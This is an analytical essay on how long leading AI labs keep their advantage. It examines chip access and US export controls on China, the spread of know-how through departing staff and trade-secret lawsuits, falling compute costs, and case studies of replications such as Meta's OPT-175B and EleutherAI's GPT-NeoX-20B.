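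Chinese developers had little practice with domestic chips between 2017 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* examined 130 Chinese language models released in that period and found that developers had trained over 90 percent of them on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained only on Chinese chips came out in January 2024.

Frontier training needs specialised chips, but they don't have to be Nvidia's. If a company loses access to Nvidia's chips and has no equally good alternative, the replacements may be slower, and its engineers will have to learn how to use them.

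### What porting software involves

Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which can run on several makers' chips, so a small model may run on a new chip within days. Getting a large model to run fast and correctly for weeks is harder.

The framework relies on kernels, short programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a particular chip. Programmers have written and refined kernels for Nvidia's chips in a system called CUDA since 2007. A team that moves to another chip relies on that maker's kernels and has to write its own where they are missing or slow. A team has more to redo if it has tuned its software closely to one chip. DeepSeek's engineers wrote some of V3's code in instructions very close to the H800's own machine language, and none of that code would carry over to an Ascend.

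Next, the team has to work out again how to divide the model among the chips, because the new ones have a different amount of memory and are connected in a different pattern. It also has to replace the software that passes results between chips and detects failures. Then it must check the arithmetic, because two chips can round numbers differently or add them in a different order, and over hundreds of thousands of steps a small difference may make the run unstable. When the error jumps on an unfamiliar chip, an engineer has to work out whether the model, the kernel or the hardware caused it.

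In September 2025, Anthropic, which runs Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, described such a fault in a public account of three bugs. The software that translates programs for Google's TPUs had an error in a routine for finding the most probable next tokens. The routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model settings and numbers of simultaneous requests, which made the fault hard to reproduce. The fault affected a model being run rather than trained, at a company with long experience of all three kinds of chip.

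Porting therefore mostly requires know-how, which a lab can acquire with time and engineers. Good chips to port to may be much harder to get, because very few companies can make them.

### The know-how behind the chips

Chipmakers use light to draw circuits on silicon, a process called lithography. Shorter wavelengths allow finer lines, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, for around $250 million each, and it told Reuters that it has never sold one to a customer in China.

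Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It had been generating EUV light since early 2025 but had not yet made a working chip. Two people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers built the machine, and that reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers' intimate knowledge of the technology. The project sought out recently retired Chinese-born engineers, offered large signing bonuses and gave recruits false names to use at work. ASML's former head of light source technology now leads a team at a Shanghai research institute that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

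Collins found much the same among the laser builders, who needed someone with a working laser to show them. The project also trains people who have never worked at ASML. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components of lithography machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a component successfully gets a bonus. The films may preserve some of what the graduates learn, but the work suggests that the project's leaders don't expect drawings to be enough.

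The main weakness of the prototype is its optics. In an EUV machine, lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, and mirrors focus it. ASML gets its optics from the German company Zeiss, which says the mirrors take months to make. The Shenzhen team has struggled to obtain anything comparable. Hiring from ASML doesn't solve this, because much of the mirror-making skill is at Zeiss. A rival that wants to build the whole machine needs know-how from several companies.

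The Chinese government aims to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001 but did not get to commercial chips until 2019. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China would get there eventually and had the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV exists. If China meets the 2030 date, it will have gone from prototype to working chips in well under ASML's 18 years, though making a few working chips is a lower standard than selling a reliable machine.

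Reports from 2026 suggest that Chinese optics and light sources are still far behind. China's leading machine of the older deep ultraviolet type contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. In October a Chinese start-up showed an EUV light source with 90 percent domestic components, but its output was 15 watts, compared with 250 watts or more for the sources in ASML's production machines. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* judged it years from viability. Jo (2026) reached a similar conclusion that month in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

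The hardware barrier is thus partly a lack of know-how from another industry, so an AI lab that is short of chips can't solve the problem by hiring AI researchers. This barrier also seems likely to last longer than most know-how barriers in AI, because a mirror-maker may wait months to see whether a change worked, while an AI developer can repeat a small trial within hours. But it protects every company with access to the best chips and gives none of them an advantage over the others.

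### Ways around a shortage

Critics of the hardware view point out that Chinese labs keep releasing good models despite years of restrictions. The labs have had several ways to get computing power, some of which have supplied far more than others.

**Smuggling.** In one case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on advanced chips with those of a made-up brand. According to 80,000 Hours, the network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, enough to train the model in the worked example in five weeks. Smuggling can therefore supply a serious training run, but hardly the millions of chips that American companies are installing, and enforcement can reduce it. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore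 fell by about 80 percent. Some of this trade may have moved elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips, which are far newer than the H100, were found in a data centre that China Telecom uses.

In the largest known breach of export controls, Huawei used a proxy company to order chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that Huawei obtained about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip. Estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips typically run to tens of thousands.

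A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without importing them by renting time in a foreign data centre. ByteDance has used a cluster in Norway, and Tencent has rented from the American company Oracle. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet to some 300 rented servers could have taken months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. An analyst at Hutong Research put the share at roughly 30 percent. Until November 2026 renting was the strongest objection to the idea that hardware controls could hold China back, because it was legal and supplied so much computing power.

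China could make its own AI chips, but SMIC, which makes Huawei's, has no EUV machines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei can't make up in quantity what it lacks in quality. It very generously assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's output would grow faster. Fast memory is a second bottleneck. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

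The argument that hardware protects the leader is strong for the next few years but weak for the longer term. Epoch AI thinks the gap in compute is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but that China's chances of catching up in chipmaking rise after that. Export restrictions may speed up that process, since Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia's chips have more reason to buy Huawei's and help improve them.

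A lab can also get more from each chip by training more efficiently. DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests, and Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with perhaps 4 × 10^25 for o1. Epoch calls the o1 figure speculative, but if it is roughly right, DeepSeek used about a tenth as much compute.

Epoch replies that efficiency narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new method halves the compute that everyone needs, a lab with ten times the chips still has ten times the effective compute, and it can read DeepSeek's papers like anyone else. Some methods also save more at larger scale, which favours the leader. But a lab that is short of chips has more reason to gamble on a radical way of saving compute, while a leader may not want to risk a very expensive run on one. Distillation also helps followers more than leaders,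 though The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* notes that it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Epoch concludes that these advantages probably do not make up for a tenfold shortage of chips, and says that its evidence is limited.

### US export controls after November 2026

American export controls have both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in 2026 it loosened the controls on China itself. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with a case-by-case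 review. Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip but not the company's best, became available to Chinese buyers under this review. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China to half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data that Reuters describes. These approvals don't show how many chips were delivered, and Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying H200s to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are made for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits.

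In November 2026 the administration turned to renting. The aim of its new rule, according to BIS (2026), is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by an American law firm, sets out the main provisions, which took effect on 19 November:

- Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
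- Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American-owned customers.
- The rule formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for the weights of AI models.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would take about 230 days to complete the worked example and more than four years to complete a run the size of Epoch's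 guess for o1. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so a company can't easily avoid it by splitting one large run between sites. The company could still rent smaller amounts at unconnected sites, which would be enough for many experiments.

An exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on shopping sites and social media. Companies such as ByteDance need many chips for these systems, and an inspector may struggle to tell from outside what a rented chip is doing.

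The legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The House has passed such a bill, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), and senators are considering bills on tracking chips and on making allies match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

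Chinese companies reacted as if the rule would matter. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access could make a future model take longer to develop and that it "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia that would have served ByteDance. Executives may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the effects, and they made these statements within days of the announcement. The deadline for existing data centres is in February 2027, and the effect on Chinese models will depend on how many of their operators get licences, drop their Chinese customers or ignore the rule.

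## The view that rivals soon catch up anyway

People who expect technical leads to be short can accept that chips and experience matter. They think a follower needs less of both than the leader did, because it knows what works, learns roughly how the leader did it, can hire people who worked on it, and trains its own model later, when the same ability takes less compute.

The best-known statement of this view is a memo by Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, which circulated inside the company in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. "Moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for whatever protects a company from its competitors. Sernau wrote that Google had "no secret sauce" and that neither Google nor OpenAI was in a position to win. He pointed to outsiders who were getting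 good results for almost nothing, such as the university researchers who trained a chatbot called Vicuna for $300.

Most of the memo's examples began with LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked that March. Outsiders fine-tuned it cheaply, but Meta had already paid for the pretraining, and hardly any outsiders had shown that they could make such a model themselves. Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with the memo, as did other researchers they asked. The memo is still worth reading for its argument about staff, which doesn't depend on LLaMA.

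### Knowing that something works

In 1954 Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and John Landy beat his time less than seven weeks later. Epoch AI uses the phrase "four minute mile" for a similar effect in AI, where one lab's breakthrough persuades others that they can do the same.

A demonstration that an idea works helps a follower decide what to attempt. Suppose testing an idea at full scale costs $100 million and success would be worth $300 million. A lab that gives the idea one chance in five expects to get back $60 million, so it doesn't run the test. Once a rival releases a model that uses the idea, the chance of success is much closer to one, and the same test looks well worth the money.

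It can also shorten the search. If there are ten plausible methods and only one works, a lab that tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average. A follower that knows which one worked needs only one, perhaps repeated a few times to get the details right. A follower that knows only that *something* worked still has to search, but it won't give up after six failures. Most AI releases fall between these two cases. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, but didn't explain how. Several other labs had reasoning models within months.

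A leading lab can delay its rivals by keeping its work secret. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that OpenAI had the work behind o1 for at least ten months before releasing it, and finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before the public saw it. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the o1 method. If so, OpenAI did not realise how much it would reveal by announcing o1.

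Followers also learn little about what the leader tried next. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. A rival without this information could have used a lot of compute finding out. Demonstrations therefore help a follower match the leader much more than overtake it, since the follower avoids only the failed approaches that came before the success.

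### Papers, rumours and released models

A follower usually knows more than the fact that a method works. In Schneider and Hauser (2024), *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, the podcaster Shawn Wang explained how unpublished methods get out of the leading labs: "honestly, just San Francisco parties". Researchers who studied or worked together talk to each other, and people who leave a company talk more freely. Wang's podcast had broadcast an early leak that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights on each token.

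The labs also publish some of their work. At the time of the interview, OpenAI had given some details of its image systems, and Google DeepMind was publishing many papers. Anthropic was publishing research on how to interpret models but nothing on how it had built Claude. Outsiders can also learn from open-weight models, because anyone can read a model's design from the files. The developers often publish a report as well, though they tend not to disclose the data mixture.

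A rumour usually conveys a design choice without the details. A follower that hears "mixture of experts" knows which papers to read, but not how the leader divided the work among the experts, what went wrong, or how the engineers fixed it. When Schneider asked whether knowing the direction was enough, Wang's co-host Alessio Fanelli said experience still mattered a lot.

Shlegeris has tried to estimate how much outsiders miss. He compares a job at a frontier AI company, with access to its private information, to a crystal ball that tells him everything he would otherwise know n months from now. He guesses that the two would be equally useful if n were 2.5, which is close to the median answer of the company staff he asked.

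Shlegeris's 2.5-month figure reflects how useful inside information would be for making AI go well, which for him mostly means safety research. It does not measure how far behind a rival is on know-how. The inside information he values most concerns how companies train their models to behave well, how they handle the problems that come up, and how far he can trust the people in charge. He puts algorithms and model design last, partly because he thinks settings such as the learning rate have little bearing on whether a model is dangerous. A rival trying to train an equally capable model would rank these things quite differently, and its number could be much higher.

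He also talks to researchers at frontier companies all the time and sometimes hears what seem to be important secrets, so he is comparing an insider with a very well-informed outsider. A new lab in another country would gain more from inside access.

His broader claim, that AI companies don't have much secret sauce, is more relevant here. He points out that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. This is reasonable evidence that the secrets these developers lack are not decisive. But he also notes that they have probably relied heavily on distillation, which would make their methods look more advanced than they are.

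Shlegeris expects the information gap to widen. Competition now pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them, which keeps outsiders well informed. If AI systems begin to speed up one company's research and it pulls clearly ahead, it could keep its best models for internal use, and gossip might stop reaching outsiders too.

### What leaves with the staff

Sernau thought secrecy was pointless for Google because its researchers kept leaving for other companies. As long as they did, he wrote, Google should assume that its rivals knew everything it knew. This is the most direct challenge to the idea that experience protects a leader, because people can take tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs, even though it is hard to steal or write down.

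Anthropic is the best example. Its founders came from OpenAI, and by one account they needed less than a year to set up infrastructure for training large models from scratch. They already had experience training such models, so their speed shows that experience can move quickly between labs, but not that it is unimportant. An equally clever team that had never trained a large model might well have taken longer.

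Anthropic's founders did not bring OpenAI's whole lead with them. In the Schneider and Hauser interview, which took place before Meta released Llama 3, Fanelli said that Anthropic had reached the level of GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4, although its founders had left OpenAI fairly recently. Anthropic soon closed that gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of many models on many tests into a single scale, on which Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, scores 1.67 and the original GPT-4 scores 1.60. So Anthropic took about a year after GPT-4's release to match it, and presumably had to learn a good deal by itself.

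Fanelli's other example was the French company Mistral, whose team came from Meta and included people who co-wrote the LLaMA paper. He thought Mistral's first models were better than LLaMA for their size. He also thought that how much knowledge departing employees take with them depends on what they worked on.

### What the law can stop

Employers in many places use non-compete clauses, which forbid staff to join a competitor for some time after they leave. In California, where most of the leading American labs are, almost all such clauses are unenforceable. As Wang put it, people there can't take a company's intellectual property but can take the knowledge they gained by working for it. A California lab can therefore sue over files or source code, but it can do very little to stop a former engineer from using a feel for when a training run is about to go wrong at a competitor.

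Two recent cases show how much the law protects the secrets themselves. In *United States v. Linwei Ding*, prosecutors charged a Google software engineer who had worked on the company's AI supercomputers. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential files to a personal account for about a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered, among other things, Google's TPU chips, the software that lets chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them in one system. Ding then founded a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that one of the company's documents cited experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

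A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the prosecution had not shown that Ding knew he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than twelve months in prison. NDTV Profit notes that this exceeded the standard range of zero to six months.

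Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

The case is weak evidence on whether stolen files are enough to rebuild such a system. Prosecutors had to prove that Ding took trade secrets, not that anyone could use them. He had also worked on the system, so his company could offer investors experience as well as documents. Wang had said that the infrastructure for very large training runs would be especially hard to steal, because it depends on hard-won expertise and may be specific to one company's data centres.

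The second case concerned whether a company is liable when its new hires are accused of taking a rival's secrets. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that eight former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its chatbot Grok, when they left to join OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in February 2026. She wrote that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", as quoted in Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*.

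xAI rewrote its complaint to focus on one engineer, Xuechen Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June the judge dismissed the case for good. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any trade secrets in the presentation, or that OpenAI induced him to misappropriate them. Asking a candidate about past work, the court held, is not the same as inducing the candidate to reveal secrets, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

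The judge ruled on xAI's allegations before any trial, so nobody established whether secrets had reached OpenAI. xAI has a separate suit against Li, who denies wrongdoing. The ruling means other labs can recruit from a competitor and ask the usual interview questions without much legal risk, as long as they don't encourage anyone to bring secrets and don't knowingly use any.

### How much one recruit can carry

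Tacit knowledge protects a lab only while the people who hold it stay. A lab can try to keep them with good pay, interesting work, plenty of chips or a mission they believe in, but it has no lasting right to what they know.

When an engineer leaves a leading lab for a rival, the rival improves and the lead shrinks. The leading lab usually keeps the engineer's knowledge, because former colleagues still know how to run the cluster. It gets worse only if the engineer was the only person who understood something.

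How far the lead shrinks depends on how much of the work one person understands. Fanelli said a frontier lab needs experts in algorithms, engineers who build the software systems, and people who can run the hardware. Somebody at OpenAI might have a unique idea, he said, but need everyone else's work to use it. Some companies also restrict what each employee can see. Shlegeris nevertheless guesses that a technical employee has more than half of the information that separates the chief executive from a well-connected outsider.

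People who leave a lab can take information with them more easily than skill, as people found when they tried to learn laser-building secondhand. An engineer who attended meetings about a training run may likewise be less useful to a rival than one who was on duty the night it went wrong. Even a group can have gaps in its knowledge, as the British veterans of Los Alamos did.

However, hiring reduces an experience barrier fastest between labs that are already close, because a follower that already trains large models doesn't need a complete team. It may be stuck on one or two problems, and a single recruit who has solved them could save it months. A new lab with no experienced staff would have to hire people from several specialities. Anthropic's and Mistral's founders could do this because colleagues left together.

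Pay affects where researchers move. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about double. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to institutions in the United States also stay there. Hiring staff from a leading lab is therefore a better way to catch up for a rich American rival, such as Meta with its recruitment drive, than for a small lab in China.

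### The falling compute cost of a fixed ability

A follower also gains from starting later, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. An influential 2024 estimate put the reduction at about threefold a year, but it covered only pretraining up to 2023. Two groups published higher estimates in December 2025.

Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, started from their single scale of ability, which covers 179 models. They assumed that among models built with the same recipe

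C = k × ln F + b

where C is the model's ability, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb while C stays the same, ln F can fall by Δb ÷ k, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k). Across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. That gives e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold a year.

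The estimate of k is the weak point because it rests on only twelve models. The second LLaMA generation alone would give a fourfold yearly reduction, and LLaMA 3.1 would give a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues put the range for k at 1 to 50.

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studies how governments could control dangerous AI. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For a fixed score on the Artificial Analysis index, it picks out each model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through these models to estimate how fast the required compute fell. Across different scores, using models from 2023 to 2025, the median reduction was 16-fold per year, and an average using the author's own weights was about 60-fold. The author's overall guess was 20-fold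 per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied how quickly methods improve among the most capable models. They left out distilled models because these also benefit from the compute used to train their teacher models. MIRI included distilled models because it wanted to know how quickly anyone can repeat what someone has already done, by whatever means, which is the right question for a follower.

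MIRI's method is more fragile, though. Each line passes through only a few models, so one wrong compute figure can change its slope a lot. Epoch AI notes in an essay on software progress that such lines have occasionally implied 30,000-fold reductions in compute a year. The method also selects the model that used the least compute each time, so it tends to pick models whose compute someone has underestimated. And developers may tune later models to do well on tests, which makes those models look more compute-efficient than they are. Epoch's best guess is a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50.

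The table applies these rates to the earlier example, a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP that takes about 174 days on a thousand chips.

| Yearly reduction | Days on 1,000 chips, one year later | Months until the compute needed falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 58 | 25 |
| 6-fold | 29 | 15 |
| 10-fold | 17 | 12 |
| 16-fold | 11 | 10 |
| 60-fold | 3 | 7 |

Even at the slowest rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's chips could, about two years later, train an equally capable model just as quickly. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't prevent a lab from reaching a given ability for long, unless the rates drop sharply.

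The lead need not disappear, because the leader benefits from the same improvements. If both labs adopt each improvement at once and the ratio of their compute doesn't change, the follower stays behind by the number of months in the last column. A faster reduction shortens the lead, but the leader can maintain it for as long as it has ten times the follower's compute.

The follower may also get less than the average improvement. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement comes from better data, which leaders can keep secret, though distillation partly gets around this. Some methods work better at larger scale. In one set of experiments, replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP but 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the same pattern holds for much larger runs, a lab with few chips benefits less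 than the table suggests.

A follower with less compute would also struggle to find the largest improvements itself. In a review published by Epoch AI, University of Chicago researchers found that the biggest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A follower can copy such an advance only after a lab with more compute has made it and the method has become known.

### What copying does not save

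Epoch AI accepts that knowledge spreads between labs but doubts that this helps followers enough to catch up. Leaders also learn from followers' papers and open-weight models. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies like Mistral, but others move the opposite way, especially from universities with few chips to companies with many.

This objection is right about how knowledge moves between labs but less convincing about how much each lab gains. A lab that is behind has more to learn from the leader than the leader has from it, even if equal numbers of people move in each direction. The exchange is probably more even for methods of saving compute.

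Epoch also found that Chinese followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying clearly hasn't made experiments unnecessary. The figures don't show how much copying saves, because these labs may be trying to invent things as well as copy them.

Even if a follower learned exactly how to build a new model on the day of its release, it would lag behind the leader because it would have to train its own. Epoch gives three months as an example of how long that might take. The leader could spend those months on its next model, which it may have started before releasing the last one.

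## What happened when outsiders tried

Followers have usually taken longer than three months, but several started late and then worked quickly. The table compares eight attempts, with time measured from the leader's announcement except in the last two rows.

| Attempt | What was public | Hardware and experience | Time | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Gopher, after GPT-3 | A long paper with GPT-3's design and settings | Plenty of both | 7 months to finish training | Better than GPT-3 |
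| EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, after GPT-3 | The same paper and some open-source training software | 96 donated chips; volunteers who had trained smaller models | 20 months to finish training | Clearly worse, with a ninth of the weights |
| Meta's OPT-175B, after GPT-3 | The same paper and better software | About 1,000 chips; an experienced industrial lab | 20 months to finish training, 23 to publish | About 2 percent worse on tests, perhaps much worse in use |
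| University of Washington's RoseTTAFold, after the protein model AlphaFold 2 | An outline of the design | 64 chips; leading specialists | 7 months | 80 against 90 on the main score |
| Chai-1 and Boltz-1, after AlphaFold 3 | A detailed paper, but no code | Modest clusters; specialists | 4 and 6 months | About equal on standard tests |
| DeepSeek-R1, after OpenAI's o1 | The general idea, but no method | Far fewer chips than OpenAI; a strong model to start from | 4 months | About equal on several tests |
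| xAI, from its founding to Grok 3 | Published research | 100,000 chips or more; founders from leading labs | 23 months | At or near the frontier |
| Meta, from its 2025 recruitment drive | Published research and open-weight models | Enormous clusters; staff from leading labs | 9 months to Muse Spark, 15 to Muse Wonder | Spark was behind; Meta says Wonder is at the frontier |

Failures are probably more common than the table suggests. A company that spends millions of dollars on a disappointing model has little reason to publish it, and the public may never hear that it tried. The attempt that fell furthest short came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that did nearly all its work on a public chat server, so it could hardly have hidden the result.

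### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier finished in late 2022, traces how similar models spread in the two years after that paper. Cottier studied nine models closely, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts.

DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta published OPT-175B, the first explicit replication that Cottier counted as successful, 23 months after the paper. The first interval ends when training finished, the second at publication. DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year, so the public heard of it only about five months before OPT-175B. Meta had finished training OPT-175B in January 2022, four months before publishing it.

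Cottier estimated that Meta's project took 78 days from its start to the finished model. For most of the 20-month delay, Meta's researchers weren't trying to replicate GPT-3, though they did train smaller language models during that time.

Waiting made the job much cheaper. Cottier estimated that the compute for the final run cost OpenAI $12 million and Meta $1.7 million. OpenAI's figure could be anywhere from $5 million to $33 million, but even the low end is well above Meta's figure. Including experiments and failed runs, the totals were about $49 million for OpenAI and $6 million for Meta. OpenAI's core team had 25 people, and Meta's had 11. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient for this work as the V100 that OpenAI had used. By then Nvidia and Microsoft had also released software for splitting large models across many chips.

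Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, with expertise second. He estimates that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project, though the ratio could be from 3 to 81. Collecting the raw training data cost well under a million dollars. He was 85 percent confident that nobody had built such a model without a company that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million.

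The cost ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures the price of a team's time once the team exists and is a poor guide to how hard it is to find one. Cottier acknowledges this, and thinks a core team needs at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion weights or more, which isn't much. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that had raised around $35 million, had a model of about GPT-3's size and ability roughly a year after the GPT-3 paper.

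Neither obstacle explains why Google was slow. It took about 18 months to finish PaLM, its first model clearly better than GPT-3. Cottier thinks Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, and mainly lacked the conviction that making language models much larger would be worthwhile. A former Google engineer told him that labs like Google clearly had the resources even before OpenAI did, but she didn't know whether building such a model would have been a priority. DeepMind was quicker partly because it had already begun to scale up its models. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, said that GPT-3 nevertheless "did add an organizational push".

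OpenAI therefore led these two companies largely because it was more willing to bet on scale, and it gave away much of that lead by publishing. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. A leader today can't expect its rivals to hold back in the same way, because every large AI company now believes that scaling works.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion weights

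EleutherAI started in July 2020 to make a public replication of GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the group's early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join as an unpaid volunteer. Some volunteers lost interest or delivered their work late.

The group first used chips that Google lent to researchers for free. According to VentureBeat, the group concluded that these could not train a model of GPT-3's size in under two years. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, then gave it access to Nvidia chips. A chip shortage delayed deliveries for months, according to the February 2022 announcement of GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI, 2022).

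EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B has 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources 20 Billion Parameter AI Language Model GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that its accuracy on several common tests fell between that of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and DaVinci, the full version. This is roughly what one would expect from its size, so EleutherAI seems to have trained the model about as well as OpenAI would have.

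People disagree about whether the group could have gone further. Sid Black, who did most of the work, told Cottier that a lack of chips had held the team back more than a lack of talent, and put the chance that the team had the skill to replicate GPT-3 at 40 to 50 percent. Cottier thought this was probably overconfident, because a larger run would have brought unforeseen problems. His own view isn't entirely clear. In one part of the study he is 65 percent confident that the team could have done it with enough compute, but in another he says only that the chance is above 20 percent.

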